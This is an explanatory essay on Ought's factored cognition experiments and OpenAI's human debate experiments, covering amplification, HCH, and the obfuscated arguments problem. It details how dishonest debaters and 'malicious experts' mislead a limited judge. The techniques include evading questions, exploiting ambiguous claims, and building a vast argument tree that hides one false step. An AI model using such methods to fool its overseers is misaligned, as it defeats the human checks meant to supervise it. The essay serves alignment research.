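# Ought's factored cognition experiments and the obfuscated arguments problem

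## What Ought set out to test, and the relay experiment of 2018

Factored cognition means doing complex thinking by splitting it into small tasks, each of which someone can solve without knowing the whole. It matters in AI safety because two proposals for supervising very capable AI systems, iterated amplification and debate, depend on it. Ought, a non-profit research group in San Francisco, tested it with human participants between 2018 and 2020. In December 2020 researchers at OpenAI, who had been running debates between people, described the obfuscated arguments problem, a difficulty for both proposals. Someone can build a large argument for a false conclusion in which even an expert who knows the conclusion is false cannot find the faulty step.

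### Supervising an expert one cannot check

Andreas Stuhlmüller, Ought's founder, explained the group's aim in a talk using the example of someone who wears glasses and is deciding whether to have laser eye surgery. One expert advises against it because the risk of complications outweighs the benefit. Another recommends it because the operation pays for itself over ten years. The asker cannot tell which answer is better, because the outcome may take years to show and the experts' reasoning draws on knowledge the asker lacks. Stuhlmüller also assumed that the experts do not care about the asker at all and want only the highest score for their answer, whether that score is money or the reward signal that trains a machine-learning system.

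Some smaller questions are easy to check, however, such as which factors the ten most relevant Reddit posts about the surgery discuss, or which factors the most recent clinical trial mentions. The asker can open the posts or the trial and see which expert summarised them better. With good answers to these questions, the asker can compare surgery and glasses on each factor and then decide between them. This approach, called recursive decomposition, splits a question into subquestions, and those into further subquestions, until someone can answer each one directly.

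The factored cognition hypothesis is that a wide range of hard questions can be answered in this way. This is a stronger claim than that teams can divide labour. Everyone in an ordinary company or laboratory knows roughly what the project is, but here each piece has to make sense to someone who has never seen the question it came from.

### Why amplification and debate need the hypothesis

Iterated amplification is a training method based on decomposition. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) describes a version in which a human H receives a question, puts subquestions to several copies of the current model X, and combines their answers. Amplify^H(X) denotes the human and the copies working together, and X is trained to predict the answers they produce. At the start X answers at random, so H is in effect working alone, and X learns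 only what H can answer unaided. Once X can handle those questions, H can delegate them and answer slightly harder ones, X learns these in turn, and the cycle repeats. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) describes the imitation-based variant as repeatedly training a model M to imitate a human who has access to M.

All this assumes that a human coordinating several copies of X does better than one copy. Christiano and colleagues require only a small improvement. If ten copies together do ten per cent better than one, the model can still learn from them, and the copies can work one after another if the task does not allow parallel work. The method can therefore work even when decomposition is very inefficient, but it fails if a question cannot be divided at all, or cannot be divided into pieces small enough to answer.

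HCH, a recursive acronym for "humans consulting HCH", is the idealised version of the process. It is a tree of people, each with little time, who may pass subquestions to further copies of themselves. If everyone asks two subquestions, a tree with d levels below the top holds 2^(d+1) − 1 people. The tree is a thought experiment about what a model trained by amplification could know at best. If no tree, however large, can answer a question, then training a model to imitate the tree gives no reason to expect the model to answer it correctly.

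Debate is another way to use the same tree. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed a zero-sum game in which two AI systems each state an answer and then take turns making short statements, after which a human judge picks the one who gave the most true and useful information. In the surgery case, the debater in favour might claim a saving over ten years, the opponent would attack that figure, and the dispute would narrow to something the judge can look up. The complete case for an answer is a tree of points and counterpoints far too large to show the judge. A debate follows a single path through it, and the hope is that an honest debater can steer the path to a weak spot in a dishonest case. Irving and colleagues' central claim is that lying is harder than refuting a lie in this game, and they treat whether this holds in any given setting as an experimental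 question.

They support it with an analogy from complexity theory, the study of how much time and memory problems require. They replace the judge with an algorithm H that runs in polynomial time, so its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question q. On its own, H can solve only problems in the class P. A debate corresponds to a formula of the form ∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ … H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, …), meaning that there is an opening statement such that, whatever the opponent replies, there is a further statement, and so on, until H accepts. If the number of turns can also grow polynomially, debate with perfect play can solve every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with polynomial memory, however long it takes. Recursion of polynomial depth, the counterpart of amplification, gives the same class. Irving and colleagues therefore call the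 two methods approximately equivalent.

The practical difference is that in amplification a human, or a model that imitates one, has to think of the subquestions, whereas in debate a strong opponent finds them. Debate therefore helps when there are too many possible subquestions for a person to search through, but not when the answer can't be broken down into steps that a limited judge can assess.

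### People in place of machines

In their paper on amplification, Christiano and colleagues tested the method on five algorithmic tasks, such as finding the distance between two points in a network, using a hand-written program instead of people to decompose the tasks. They noted that the results did not show whether people can decompose interesting real tasks.

Ought took up that question in its factored cognition project. Shortly before the relay, it described the project as exploring whether agents who do not know the big picture can answer difficult questions by each doing a small piece of the thinking. At that point Ought had a $525,000 grant from the Open Philanthropy Project and two prototype programs for building trees of questions. It had not yet run any serious experiments, only informal trials with one user at a time.

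Ought used human participants because the machine learning of 2018 could not do open-ended work of this kind. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* cites Ought's project as an earlier example of research that combines the two fields, and recommends more such research, particularly for tasks beyond the machine learning of the day. Stuhlmüller also saw a good deal of overlap between delegating to a human expert and delegating to a machine, since both raise the same problem of incentives. Each participant, with a few minutes and no background, stood in for one copy of a model. The substitution is imperfect because people, unlike copies of a model, differ in skill, and this difference turned out to matter.

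### Ten minutes each

The relay ran from September to November 2018. Ben Goldhaber led it and wrote the software, and he and Owain Evans published an account of it in July 2020. Players worked on puzzles from Project Euler, a website of problems that require both mathematics and programming. A simple one asks how many ways there are to write 100 as a sum of at least two positive integers. The first player started with only the problem, a shared document for notes and an editor for code. After ten minutes, a second player who was new to the problem took over the notes and code. The chain ended when a player computed the right answer, which the website could confirm automatically.

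A total of 103 programmers volunteered and put in 48 hours of work. They started 40 problems, 25 of which reached chains of more than five people, and solved four. At the end of 2018, Ought had reported nearly the same figures: 98 users, 281 attempts, about 47 hours, and four solutions.

Goldhaber and Evans estimated that one of their players working alone would need 20 to 90 minutes per problem, and they expected the relay to be a good deal slower. The relay solved four of the forty problems, but a solo programmer stopped at the same points would also have left some unfinished. The 48 hours of work made up 288 ten-minute turns, an average of 72 minutes per problem, which is less than the slower problems would take a solo player with no handovers. One chain ran to 41 players, and without it the average falls to about 63 minutes. The 15 problems whose chains never got past five people had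 50 minutes at most.

In 48 hours, a capable person who spent 90 minutes on each problem and finished one before starting the next could solve 32 problems, whereas the relay solved four. Handing over work surely caused some of that shortfall. Spreading effort over forty problems and participants' limited skill also contributed. Ought noted that not every participant could have solved these problems alone, which makes it hard to blame any particular failure on the decomposition. Nobody tested solo players on the same problems with the same total time, which would have separated these causes. Goldhaber and Evans concluded only that a relay of inexperienced players is probably less efficient on such puzzles, and they underlined the "probably". Even a firm finding of inefficiency would not rule out amplification, given how low Christiano and colleagues set the bar. A finding that relays cannot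 solve such problems at all would be much more damaging, but the four solutions show that they can solve at least some.

The most instructive failure was the 41-player chain that worked on Pandigital Step Numbers, a problem that asks for a count of numbers that contain all ten digits and in which neighbouring digits differ by one. The players made substantial progress. Their program recorded which digits a number had used so far, but one line wrongly marked the number's first digit as unused. The mistake was still there when the last player took over, and by then the code had grown too much for a player to find it in ten minutes. Goldhaber and Evans think the mistake probably contributed to the failure. Another chain solved its problem, Prize Strings, in three attempts, with players building quickly on each other's work. A third group, after 13 attempts, missed the answer to its problem by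 one part in the eighth decimal place.

One participant later recalled that bad turns began with a ten-page document full of things earlier players had tried, with no clear next step, and that reading it took the whole ten minutes. Good turns began with a self-contained task. In a problem about primes, for instance, somebody had written that the group needed a fast test for whether a number is prime, and a newcomer could program that in ten minutes without understanding the rest. Debugging was harder because it often required understanding the problem and the code together.

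Players worked out some remedies themselves, tagging their notes so that successors could see what to skip and spending whole turns tidying up. Ought found it helpful for players to use part of their turn to prepare the next player's, write tests for subproblems, and keep a list of tasks that marked which were ready to do. These habits all take practice. New players tended to push for as much progress of their own as they could, and needed several turns to learn to leave the problem in a better state for the next person. The 103 players took 288 turns in total, so the average player had fewer than three.

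The relay also tested a loose version of the hypothesis. Players did not have to break a problem into self-contained parts, and anyone who felt able could try to solve the whole problem. In the same months, Ought tested the stricter version in seven one-hour sessions on a program called Mosaic. Groups of seven to ten people, mostly from AI research organisations, worked on decomposed questions. In all but one session, these were reading-comprehension questions from the SAT, the American college admissions test. Each participant saw one node of the tree, usually for 90 seconds. Questions that take a person five to ten minutes took the groups at least one to two hours, so they finished only a few. Ought was still confident that they could learn to solve such questions reliably with more time and practice. It described factored cognition as neither surprisingly easy nor surprisingly hard, and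 called all its work so far exploratory. When a reader asked Goldhaber what the relay had shown, he said he thought there was not much to conclude, since the choice of problems, the teams or the software could have been at fault.

### Wentworth's reading and the replies

In August 2022 the alignment researcher John Wentworth argued that people are bad at factoring problems, that anyone who has worked at a company of more than a dozen people knows this, and that the relay experiment had now confirmed it. He described HCH as an infinite bureaucracy that would fail as bureaucracies do, because coordination is scarce even among people who honestly want to help. He granted that some problems factor well, citing production lines. But he argued that a plan that relies on decomposition has to factor every subproblem it meets, so it fails if people cannot factor even one. He labelled the piece a one-sided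 statement of his intuitions, not his considered view.

Wentworth's account of the experiment is unreliable in places. He remembered turns of about five minutes, though he said he was unsure of the figure; players had ten. He recalled hearing from Paul Christiano in the summer of 2019 about an upcoming Ought experiment, but the relay had ended more than half a year earlier, so either the date is wrong or Christiano meant a different experiment. His description of the play came from one participant, who told him that the notes were mostly useless and that eventually one person, usually the same one, would ignore them and solve the problem in a single turn. Wentworth thought this basically matched the published account. That account does describe messy notes, but Goldhaber and Evans mention no such lone solver, and Prize Strings followed the opposite pattern. They also expressly declined to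 infer that relays are much less efficient than ordinary work.

So the relay adds little to Wentworth's case, which depends on his evidence from companies and other institutions. The best replies addressed that evidence.

Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, had predicted the poor result before anyone played. For one hard problem he had guessed a slowdown of more than fifty times, or over 1,500 players. For a 45-minute problem he thought it plausible that the fifth person would work out the answer alone and disregard the first four. He still expected decomposition to work better with AI systems, for reasons that an experiment with strangers working ten minutes each could not test. He argued that copies of one model trained to do a task would not have the private aims that office workers have. Wentworth doubted this, since most of the proposals build their trees from imitations of humans.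 Shah also argued that after 100 rounds of amplification with two subquestions each, the model approximates an organisation of 2^100 members, which may be able to use strategies that no human organisation can. Wentworth answered that, as far as anyone has observed, bureaucracies get worse as they grow. His argument seems stronger, because the trend among real organisations supports it and nobody has evidence about organisations of the size Shah describes.

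Wei Dai, himself a sceptic about HCH, asked why lessons from institutions should carry over to it. Economic theories of the firm trace most inefficiency to people having different interests. If everyone had the same interests and there was unlimited free labour, it would no longer be obvious what would go wrong. Wentworth replied that much of the difficulty is a shortage of information, which shared interests don't fix. He had worked at start-ups of about twenty people that had coordination problems even though nearly everyone had the same goals. He also described a failure that needs no bad intentions, in which someone deep in the tree drops the assigned subquestion and instead sends up a message that they say the person at the top urgently needs to hear. If the message is persuasive enough, each level passes it upwards, and in a very large tree the messages that reach the top will be the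 most persuasive ones, whether or not they are true. Wei Dai's challenge to the analogy still partly stands, because this example is a conjecture about HCH and not something anyone has seen happen in an institution.

A commenter who had worked on hardware design teams agreed with Wentworth. He wrote that ten people can design a better device than one, but only if they constantly explain things to each other, until their understanding of the project largely overlaps. The best fix for a problem with a laser may be a change to an algorithm, which someone who sees only the laser won't find. He thought that replacing the ten with a hundred people who each spend a tenth of the time would wreck the project. His objection challenges the hypothesis more directly than anything in the relay, because if he is right, the pieces of such a task can't be self-contained at all.

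Wentworth conceded Shah's point that people who set up an elaborate procedure for working together must teach it to every new member, whereas designers who use one model throughout have to teach the procedure only once. He said that if so much depends on this, testing such procedures on humans should be a high priority, and he credited Ought with doing roughly that. By the end of 2018 Ought had decided to work with stable teams that could get better at decomposing questions, and in 2019 it switched from producing answers to judging answers that others had produced.

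## Judging answers and arguments piece by piece, 2019 to January 2020

In the relay and the Mosaic sessions, participants broke a task into parts and worked out the answer themselves, which Ought calls factored generation. In March 2019 Ought switched to factored evaluation, in which participants divide up the work of judging answers that someone else has produced. For a question about the nouns in a sentence, a participant in factored generation has to list them, while a participant in factored evaluation picks the better of two proposed answers.

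### Why Ought stopped producing answers

One reason was Ought's conclusion, after a few experiments, that breaking down any task of interesting complexity takes an extremely large tree of questions. To save work, Ought had added "oracles" to Mosaic in 2018. These participants had full background information and no limits, and they directly answered the subquestions that were least useful for testing whether decomposition works. The others could then concentrate on the difficult branches. Someone still had to choose those branches, and the obvious candidates were adversaries who win if they find a case where decomposition fails. A set-up in which experts answer questions and an opponent picks out the doubtful answers is close to factored evaluation, since the participants with little context mainly have to check disputed answers.

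Ought also saw little point in building an answer from small pieces when an expert or a machine-learning system could already give one, provided that someone could tell whether it was good. Checking an answer is often easier than finding one, as with a Sudoku. Another reason to focus on evaluation was that it gives a score for any answer, which can be used in training. A tree of people producing answers gives a model examples to imitate, but no model imitates perfectly, and the examples alone do not show which differences from them matter.

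Ought kept working on generation because it expected real systems to combine generating answers with judging them. It used GPT-2, a language model from OpenAI, to break questions into parts, such as which of Ernest Rutherford's schools has the latest founding date. The system looked up the parts on Google, combined the results and answered about 30% of the questions in one dataset correctly. On estimation problems, such as the number of cells in a frog, GPT-2's decompositions matched the human ones 15% of the time. Ought called these results weak initial evidence that training language models to decompose questions might work, but the judging experiments still needed people.

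### Music reviews and a malicious expert

These experiments tested whether a weak judge can supervise experts who know more and have more time. Ought created the difference in knowledge by giving the experts a text the judge could not read. In a talk in June 2019, Stuhlmüller used a Wikipedia article on Project Habakkuk, a British plan from the Second World War to build an aircraft carrier out of ice and wood pulp. One expert answers that the plan had fundamental problems, and the other that it could have worked if military commanders had not opposed it. A judge who has not read the article can't choose between the answers, but can ask for the best argument for one side. An expert might then mention that a television programme built a boat from the same material. The judge asks whether the builders thought this would work at full scale, and a quote from the article shows that they doubted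 it.

By October 2019 Ought was using album reviews from the music magazine Pitchfork. The main question was what the reviewer thought of the album. A judge could read at most 650 characters, which was never a whole review. Two experts, whom Ought called honest and malicious, could read all of it and proposed answers. They correspond to the honest and dishonest debaters in debate. Stuhlmüller had explained in his talk that the honest expert was to be as accurate as possible, while the malicious expert was to write something plausible but clearly wrong to anyone who read the whole text. Malicious experts won by fooling the judge. Honest experts had no such incentive at that stage, and Ought relied on them to do their job.

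The judge could ask up to six questions before choosing. Each question started a new game, in which a different judge had to decide which expert's answer to that question was the honest one. This judge could ask questions too, and the process repeated until a judge chose without asking any. Experts could not misquote the review or lie about where a quote came from, though they could mislead the judge in other ways. A dispute could therefore end with a judge reading the reviewer's own words.

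Factored evaluation succeeds only if the honest answer wins consistently, even against a very strong malicious expert. In October 2019 Ought reported that it had not yet shown that the honest answer does.

Ought was disappointed that good strategies did not emerge. It had expected players who wanted to win and received feedback to work out which questions to ask. Many of their strategies suited only the rules of this game and Pitchfork reviews. Ought decided that a few people, preferably with a background in probability and logic, needed to work on strategy in concentrated stretches. It did collect some promising ideas, though it thought none sufficient on its own. Erol Can Akbaba suggested splitting each answer into separate claims and having the experts provide evidence for each one. Paul Christiano and William Saunders suggested that the judge always ask the experts what procedure to use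 for deciding between the answers, and then follow it. Saunders and Mati Roy suggested having the experts write out a complete hierarchical argument for each answer at the start, so that judges only had to check it.

Participants also made mistakes, however skilled they were. They misread a question or the text, and a single mistake could let the malicious expert win. Ought's first remedy was ensembling, in which several people do the same subtask and a vote decides between their answers.

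That adds work, and trees could still grow large with evaluation. If the first judge uses all six questions and each of the six new judges does the same, the tree has 42 subquestions. Another round would bring the total to 258. One of Ought's trees, which it described as an extreme example, ran for more than two months and also reached 42 subquestions. Twenty-two participants worked on 195 assignments in it, and the main question still had no answer.

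Ought could not tell whether a strategy worked if the trees never finished, so it introduced a version of the game called Most Interesting Branch. The two experts agree to explore one path down the tree and accept each other's answers everywhere else. With six questions per judge, a full tree six levels deep has nearly 56,000 subquestions, while a single path through it has six. Debate, as Irving and colleagues described it, also follows a single path. Both methods depend on the honest side knowing where the other side's case is weak, an assumption that OpenAI's experiments later put in doubt. If the honest expert agrees to the wrong path, they may have conceded the false answer.

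### One step of an argument at a time

Ought now decided to devise strategies in house and test them on very small trees. It published this work in January 2020 as *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time*, by Saunders, Ben Rachbach, Owain Evans, Zachary Miller, Jungwon Byun and Stuhlmüller. Experts wrote out the whole argument in advance, much as Saunders and Roy had proposed, and judges only checked it, without asking questions.

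An Ought employee, acting as an expert, read a randomly chosen film review by Roger Ebert and wrote a main claim about it, which Ought calls the root claim. The expert had to consider the claim either at least 90% likely or at most 10% likely to be true. One example was that the film takes a progressive stance on gender relations. The same expert built a claim tree, with subclaims supporting the root claim and quotes from the review supporting each subclaim. Another expert who had read the review added rebuttals, which could only be further quotes.

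Each judge saw only one step of the tree. Some judges saw the root claim with its subclaims and estimated how likely it was to be true if all the subclaims were. Others saw one subclaim with its quotes and estimated how likely that subclaim was to be true. Both groups also saw the rebuttals for their step. In debate, the judge usually sees the whole exchange before deciding.

At least four people judged each step, and Ought combined their estimates by taking a chosen percentile. For example, the 25th percentile of 10, 20, 30 and 40% is 17.5%. A step counted as valid if the combined estimate was above a chosen threshold. A claim counted as true only if every step in its tree was valid, which Ought calls the weakest-link rule.

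Ought tested each claim at three depths. At depth 0, judges saw only the root claim. At depth 1, they saw the root claim with quotes for and against it, and at depth 2 they judged the full tree, which had 4.2 steps on average. Ought built 51 trees and analyzed only the 49 that had enough judgments for every step, 24 with true root claims and 25 with false ones. Judges made 2,722 judgments in total, 1,552 of them at depth 2.

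In the results below, precision is the share of accepted claims that were true, recall is the share of true claims that the method accepted, and accuracy is the share of all verdicts that were correct. Ought cared most about precision because it mainly wanted to avoid accepting false claims.

| Depth | Percentile | Threshold | Precision | Recall | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 72nd | 59% | 1.00 | 0.08 | 0.55 |
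| 1 | 30th | 69% | 0.82 | 0.36 | 0.65 |
| 2 | 1st | 23% | 0.91 | 0.42 | 0.69 |
| 2 | 1st | 29% | 0.90 | 0.38 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 25th | 50% | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.59 |
| 2 | 50th | 75% | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.55 |

The first three rows use the settings that gave the highest recall with precision above 80%. Ought picked these settings separately for each depth after seeing the data. The counts used in the rows for depths 0 and 1 cover all 51 trees, although the analysis was supposed to cover 49.

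The depth-0 row shows roughly how much this fitting inflates the results. Judges who saw only the claim gave a median estimate of 50% for true and false claims alike, and when they had to choose, they were right about only 20 of the 51 claims. Fitted settings still gave them perfect precision, because the method accepted just two claims and both happened to be true. The fitted accuracy was 0.55, only slightly above the 0.51 that rejecting every claim would have given.

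At depth 2 the method accepted 11 claims, 10 of them true, and rejected the other 14 true claims. That is much better than guessing, but it depends on an extremely cautious setting. With the 1st percentile, the lowest estimate for a step practically determines the result, so one sceptical judge can cause a whole tree to be rejected. With the 25th percentile and a threshold of 50%, which seems reasonable in advance, four in ten accepted claims were false.

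The settings mattered so much because judges disagreed widely about the same step. They also tended to believe what they read, and their average estimate was above 50% for most steps, even steps whose claims the experts had written as false. The judgments still contained some information, because at the 25th percentile, nine of the 25 trees for false claims had a step below 25%, compared with one of the 24 trees for true claims.

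### How judging errors accumulate

The weakest-link rule rejects a larger share of sound arguments as trees grow. Suppose judges accept each sound step independently with probability p. A sound tree with k steps is then accepted with probability p^k. If p is 0.8 and the tree has four steps, this is 0.8⁴, or about 0.41, so the rule rejects more than half of sound four-step arguments. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) derives the same formula for language models whose reasoning has to be right at every step, also assuming independent errors.

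The figure of 0.41 is close to the recall of 0.42 at depth 2, but this is probably a coincidence. Recall was only 0.36 at depth 1, where trees had a single step, so the number of steps cannot be the main reason the method missed so many true claims.

The calculation matters more for the trees that Ought wanted to build next. Ought hoped that a depth-5 tree could reliably settle a larger set of claims, and eventually wanted to evaluate claims about whole collections of books. If every claim above the bottom level rests on three subclaims, a depth-5 tree has 1 + 3 + 9 + 27 + 81 = 121 steps. A sound tree would then survive about twice in a trillion attempts at p = 0.8. Judges would have to accept 99.4% of sound steps to give it an even chance. A single path has only five steps and would survive about a third of the time at p = 0.8, which is another advantage of Most Interesting Branch.

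A more lenient rule could average the steps' scores, though a bad step might then go unnoticed among good ones. For language models solving math problems, *Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency* (2026) compared taking the weakest step's score, multiplying the scores and averaging them. The choice had only a small effect on average accuracy.

Voting on each step helps much more, as long as the mistakes are random. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) calculates that with enough votes a model can probably get through a million steps without a mistake, even if a single attempt at a step fails almost one time in ten. But voting can't correct a mistake that most of the voters share. In *LEAD* (2026), the model o4-mini played a puzzle called Checkers Jumping with 32 votes at every step, and its accuracy was still limited by how reliably it could carry out a move it had already chosen.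 More votes would have reduced the effect of disagreements among Ought's judges, but wouldn't have corrected their shared tendency to believe a claim.

### Evidence that does not fit in a quote

Ought examined the depth-2 errors made using the 25th percentile and a threshold of 50%. It discussed nine false positives, which are false claims that the method accepted, although its precision and accuracy figures match a count of eight. In eight of the nine, judges did not notice that some key evidence was missing, and in eight an individual step was too complex, so many trees had both faults.

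One false claim was that a film features a group of high-school activists. In the supporting quotes, the reviewer called the activists "rich kids angry at their parents" and the film a movie about "slumming brats". Without the rest of the review, these words suggest teenagers. The reviewer meant immature people in their twenties, which is clear from other remarks in the review, such as one that a member of the group is a college graduate. In Ought's description of the general pattern, a false claim S looks likely given only a short quote q, with P(S | q) above 0.6, but unlikely given the whole text t as well, with P(S | q, t) below 0.1. The evidence against the claim may be scattered through a review of 5,000 characters, while the rebuttal had room for only 200.

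In another tree, the root claim was that a reviewer was glad a film's political statement had reached the world despite a ban in China. The subclaims mentioned the film's politics and the reviewer's excitement that the film was spreading despite the ban. But the reviewer wanted people to see the film's artistic treatment of history. Nothing in the subclaims linked the excitement to the politics, and judges missed the gap. The person writing the rebuttal could not point it out either, because no quote from the review could show that a piece of evidence was missing.

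The rules for rebuttals contributed to both failures at least as much as decomposition did. If the rules had let experts make new claims in rebuttals and support them with quotes, the second expert could have written that the activists are adults and cited the college graduate. Ought proposed this change but had not tested it.

The twelve false negatives, true claims that the method rejected, are harder to dismiss. Mistakes by the experts who wrote the claims and trees contributed substantially to eight of them, and better quality control might have prevented those. In six trees, the evidence was ambiguous or indirect. One review describes how Ruth, an essentially decent woman, puts up with an old racist at work, a driver whose truck pours out smoke, and a stranger who spoils the plot of her book, until she snaps. The paragraph as a whole is favourable, but the review never says outright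 that the film is good, and no single sentence in the paragraph conveys much about the film's quality. Ought expected larger trees to handle such cases. They might, if someone can describe the paragraph's effect in subclaims that a judge can check, but a larger tree also gives judges more steps where they can go wrong.

### Depth 1 against depth 2

Ought listed many limitations. The expert who wrote a claim also built its tree, and experts were told to choose claims that depth-2 trees support best. The experts were employees who knew the purpose of the experiment, and the claims required only small inferences from the text. The number of judgments per step varied, and the instructions to judges changed slightly during the experiment. Many participants judged several steps of the same tree, although Ought tried to avoid this and excluded judgments from people who said this had influenced them.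 The wide disagreement suggested that the task was unclear, and Ought thought it might be worth starting with something simpler, such as arguments about arithmetic.

The most serious limitation is that Ought did not show that depth 2 works better than depth 1. With the fitted settings, depth 2 accepted one more true claim and one fewer false claim, a difference far too small to be meaningful in a sample of about fifty. Depth-2 judges who assessed root claims also had an advantage, because they could see up to 400 characters of subclaims, while depth-1 judges saw 200 characters of quotes. This comparison matters most for the factored cognition hypothesis because Ought combined judgments about different parts of an argument only at depth 2. A depth-1 tree has only one step, so its results show that quotes help people judge a claim, which nobody doubted. Ought suggested that the two depths might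 be too close together for a difference to show.

Ought never published a test of deeper trees. In June 2019 Stuhlmüller had hoped for relatively conclusive evidence within about a year, at least for limited sets of questions. Evans (2020) shared the results on the discussion forum LessWrong in *Update on Ought's experiments on factored evaluation of arguments*. Wei Dai later commented there that the results did not seem very conclusive and asked whether this was the final update. Ought had finished the factored evaluation experiments at the end of 2019, and it went on to build Elicit, a tool for forecasters.

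## The obfuscated arguments problem and what it means for decomposition, 2019 to 2021

While Ought was testing judges on music and film reviews, a team at OpenAI was running physics debates between people. Its main members were Beth Barnes, Paul Christiano, Long Ouyang and Geoffrey Irving. They wanted to find debate rules that would let a judge who knows little physics get right answers from people who know more.

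### Physics debates at OpenAI

*Writeup*, published by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues in February 2020, describes debates they ran in the second half of 2019. They took their questions from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short puzzles that require a careful grasp of concepts but little calculation. One question is what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble in it melts. One debater defended the right answer honestly, the other defended a worse answer, and the judge had at most ten minutes to read the debate and decide. The team needed honesty to have a clear and systematic advantage, which a small average gain would not have shown, so it wanted judges to be right more than 90% of the time.

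At first the debaters exchanged free-text statements of up to 350 characters. This didn't work reliably even with smart, motivated judges who spent about an hour on a debate. Dishonest debaters ignored awkward questions, pretended not to understand them or asked new ones, and judges lost track of which objections still needed an answer. The team then introduced structured recursion, in which each debater supports an answer with a few short claims and objects to the opponent's claims. One disputed objection becomes the subject of the next round, and the process repeats until the judge can decide the whole debate on one narrow point.

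However, short claims were often ambiguous. Suppose a dishonest debater says that there are five primes up to 10, because there are three up to 5 and two between 5 and 10. The second count is right only if "between" includes 5, but then the debater has counted 5 twice. The dishonest debater can choose whichever meaning protects the part under attack. Cross-examination prevents this by letting the honest debater question a copy of the dishonest debater from the moment the statement was made. The copy does not know which part is under attack. If its answers are consistent, the honest debater knows which part to attack, and if not, they can show the judge the contradiction. Nobody can copy a person, so the team proposed that human debaters go back and replay the debate whenever an answer surprised the other side.

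### Arguments too big for either debater

The February 2020 write-up also described a weakness these rules did not fix, which the team called the long computation problem. The rules treated an argument as correct if the opponent could not show a flaw in it. A dishonest debater could exploit this by making a long or confusing argument that neither side fully understood.

Barnes ran into the problem while playing both sides of a debate about whether one of two pipes squirts water farther than the other. Without friction, the distances had to be equal, because otherwise someone could build a perpetual motion machine. But Bernoulli's principle, that pressure is lower where a fluid flows faster, seemed to imply a higher pressure in one of the pipes. As the honest debater, Barnes was fairly sure this argument was wrong but couldn't say where. A judge might have preferred the perpetual-motion argument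 because it was simpler. The team did not want to rely on such overall impressions, which seemed less likely to work in fields the judge doesn't understand.

By December 2020 the team regarded the problem as much more general. Barnes and Christiano called it the obfuscated arguments problem in *Debate update*. Both debaters know that the conclusion of an obfuscated argument is false. A few faulty steps make it invalid, but the argument is too large for a simple search to find them, and neither debater knows where they are. The honest debater can only say that each step has a small chance of being wrong.

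An honest argument can look much like an obfuscated one. It may be long and have many steps, and a few mistakes may be enough to invalidate it. A dishonest debater can then claim that it contains a mistake somewhere but is too large to search. The honest debater has to convince the judge that the opponent could have found a mistake if there were one. That may not be true, and even if it is, the honest debater may know it only from experience with many similar problems, which is hard to convey in a debate.

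Whether the argument is honest or obfuscated, the judge sees a complicated argument that one debater says is probably sound and the other says probably has a flaw. The steps the judge checks are all correct in an honest argument and almost all correct in an obfuscated one.

Barnes and Christiano illustrated this with RSA-2048, a number too large for the debaters to factor. The dishonest debater says it has no prime factor below some number X and none above X, so it has none. The honest debater can prove the number is composite but can't say which half of the dishonest argument is wrong. Barnes and Christiano did not expect this example to fool a judge, because the honest proof is short enough that an opponent should be able to find any mistake in it. They thought honest and dishonest arguments about physics could be harder to tell apart.

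### Building an argument with one false step

A dishonest debater can use formal logic to hide the flaw in an argument. To defend a false claim F, the debater picks a statement A that is as likely to be true as false, then derives F from two claims, A and A ⇒ F ("if A, then F"). An implication is false only when its premise is true and its conclusion is false. F is false, so A ⇒ F is false exactly when A is true. This means exactly one of the two claims is false, but someone who doesn't know whether A is true can't tell which.

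The dishonest debater then defends each claim in the same way, using two more statements, B and C, that are also as likely to be true as false. The claim A follows from B ⇒ A and (B ⇒ A) ⇒ A. The claim A ⇒ F follows from C ⇒ (A ⇒ F) and (C ⇒ (A ⇒ F)) ⇒ (A ⇒ F). This gives a tree with four leaves, and the truth values of A, B and C determine which leaf is false.

| A | B | C | The only false leaf |
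|---|---|---|---|
| False | True | Either | B ⇒ A |
| False | False | Either | (B ⇒ A) ⇒ A |
| True | Either | True | C ⇒ (A ⇒ F) |
| True | Either | False | (C ⇒ (A ⇒ F)) ⇒ (A ⇒ F) |

If A is true, both leaves that support A are true, because an implication with a true conclusion is always true. A ⇒ F is then false, so C ⇒ (A ⇒ F) is false if C is true. If C is false, C ⇒ (A ⇒ F) is true, and the remaining leaf is false because it has a true premise and a false conclusion. The same reasoning applies to B when A is false. If A, B and C are independent, each leaf has a one in four chance of being the false one.

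The debater can keep splitting leaves using new statements. A true leaf splits into two true ones, and a false leaf into one true and one false. After d rounds of splitting, the tree has N = 2^d leaves, and exactly one is false. A judge who checks m different leaves at random finds the false one with probability m/N. With 20 rounds there are 1,048,576 leaves, and a judge who checks a thousand of them has about a 0.1% chance of finding the false one.

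Suppose the judge initially thinks a sound argument and an obfuscated one are equally likely. After checking a share f of the leaves without finding a fault, the judge should assign a probability of 1/(2 − f) to the argument being sound. To reach 90%, the judge has to check eight-ninths of the leaves. Random checks work much better on a robust argument, whose conclusion can be false only if many of its steps are. If one leaf in a hundred must be false for the conclusion to be false, 300 random checks find a false leaf about 95% of the time, however large the tree is.

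Barnes and Christiano concluded that a judge can trust an argument only if it is small enough to search for errors or robust enough to judge by random checks. They believed that many important decisions could not be justified by either kind of argument.

### What limited debaters can prove

Cross-examination raises Irving and colleagues' result for debate with perfect play from PSPACE to NEXP. NEXP is the class of problems in which a correct "yes" has a proof, possibly exponentially long, that a computer can check in exponential time. Both results assume that the debaters have unlimited computing power. In the logic example, such debaters would work out whether A, B and C are true and point to the false leaf.

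The OpenAI team always expected real debaters to have limited computing power, but hoped that a model's compact representations of a problem would let it pick out the right parts of an enormous argument for the judge to check. By December 2020 Barnes and Christiano thought this too optimistic. They argued that if the debaters can do only a polynomial amount of computation, the judge can trust only answers to problems in MA, the class in which every correct "yes" has a polynomial-length proof that a randomized polynomial-time checker can verify with high probability.

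In practice, the whole argument must therefore be short enough for the debaters to produce in language the judge understands. One reader suggested that both debaters write out their full arguments at the start, so that each could quote faulty passages from the other's. Barnes replied that this would work and was close to how the team would probably run debate, but that it could not handle problems beyond MA.

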